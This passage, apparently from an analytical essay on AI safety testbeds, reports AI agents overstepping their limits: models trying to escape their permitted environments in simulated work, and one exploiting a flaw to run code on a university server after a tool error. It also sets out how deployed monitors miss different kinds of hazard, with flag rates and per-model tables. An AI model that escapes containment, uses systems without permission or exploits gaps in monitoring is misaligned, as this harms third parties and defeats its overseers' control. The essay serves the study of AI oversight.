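People disagree about what the incidents imply for ordinary use. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who stresses that people asked these systems to hack and gave them the means. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo is more worried because similar behaviour has appeared at several companies that have strong reasons to prevent it.

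Mitchell's point is a good reason not to apply AISI's 8.2% to an agent that answers customers' emails. But the behaviour also occurs outside hacking tasks. In Anthropic's simulations of ordinary software and data work, Mythos 5 tried to leave its permitted environment in 59% of runs. Some of the October cases also began with harmless jobs. In one, Mythos Preview was doing a scientific analysis when a university's online tool returned an error, and the model then exploited a flaw to run its calculation on the university's server.

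### What monitoring in use can tell us

Developers have published a few rates from their own monitoring. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's offline monitor flags roughly one or two transcripts per thousand, and calculate from OpenAI's disclosures that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 of its internal coding sessions reached human review. In the monitoring of Mythos Preview, clearly dishonest behaviour and unauthorised data transfers each appeared in fewer than 1 in 500,000 completions.

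Flag rates don't measure how often hazards occur, because monitors raise some false alarms and miss some hazards. If a monitor flags 0.15% of transcripts, every flag might be a false alarm. If it instead raises no false alarms but catches only half of the hazardous transcripts, 0.3% of transcripts would be hazardous.

New safeguards will also change the recorded rates. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that ends a test when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access. Safeguards like this will mean fewer attacks succeed, even if models attempt just as many, so companies should record blocked attempts separately.

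The strongest check on a testbed would compare how the same overseers handle similar hazards in the test and in use, as the mammography study did with cancers. The simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident is a weaker check. It reproduces that model's willingness to attack outsiders, but Anthropic designed it after the incident and partly to reproduce that behaviour. Predictions made before anyone knew the outcome would be more convincing. Anthropic's pre-release tests failed by that standard, and Anthropic says that building evaluations that represent behaviour in deployment is an open research problem.

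### Do rankings carry over?

A testbed might show which overseer is better even if it gets every miss rate wrong. Suppose two monitors miss 10% and 20% of hazards in a test, and both rates triple in use because real hazards are harder. The first monitor then misses 30% and the second 60%, so the first is still the better choice. A company choosing between them may need only the ranking.

This argument holds if moving from test to use affects both monitors in much the same way. It can fail if the mix of hazards changes and each monitor is better at catching some kinds, because the ranking then depends on how common those kinds are. A monitor that misses a smaller share of every kind will miss fewer hazards in total whatever the mix.

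Anthropic's monitors are an example of the second case. Auto mode would have stopped the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 attacks but probably not the research model's. The offline monitor would have caught the Opus 4.7 and research-model attacks but probably not the Mythos 5 one. A testbed full of hazards like the Mythos 5 attack would favour auto mode, and one full of hazards like the research model's would favour the offline monitor. (In practice, auto mode also has the advantage of acting before the harm.)

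Ranking by misses alone would favour a third option, the classifiers that stop customers from using Claude for cyberattacks. They would have blocked all three incidents, but soon after processing the instructions, because the assigned task is openly an attack. Anthropic leaves these classifiers out of security tests because they flag too much.

A very large difference between overseers is more likely than a small one to hold in real use. In Anthropic's swapped-prompt experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while human testers refused 13.6%. It would be surprising if people at work did better than auto mode on similar commands. But the experiment doesn't show which would do better on a run like the research model's, where auto mode would have blocked only 7% of actions and nobody tested human reviewers.

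Rankings of agents seem even less stable. Anthropic ran eight models through both the simulated security exercise and the test of whether they leave their permitted environment:

| Model | Severe harm in the security exercise | Tried to leave the permitted environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
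| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is zero, so a model's rank in one test did not help predict its rank in the other. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worst across all its replications, but Sonnet 4.6 has a higher rate in the second column. In a third scenario, based on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, all eight models scored zero. Anthropic is right to have reservations about how precisely these tests rank its models.

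These rankings cover only eight models and measure how agents behave, which may vary more between situations than an overseer's skill does. But GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at explaining failures in the simulated shop and the worst at preventing them live, so overseers' rankings can change too. A developer choosing between two monitors could compare them on several kinds of hazard, at the same false-alarm rate, and rely on the ranking only if the same monitor does better each time.
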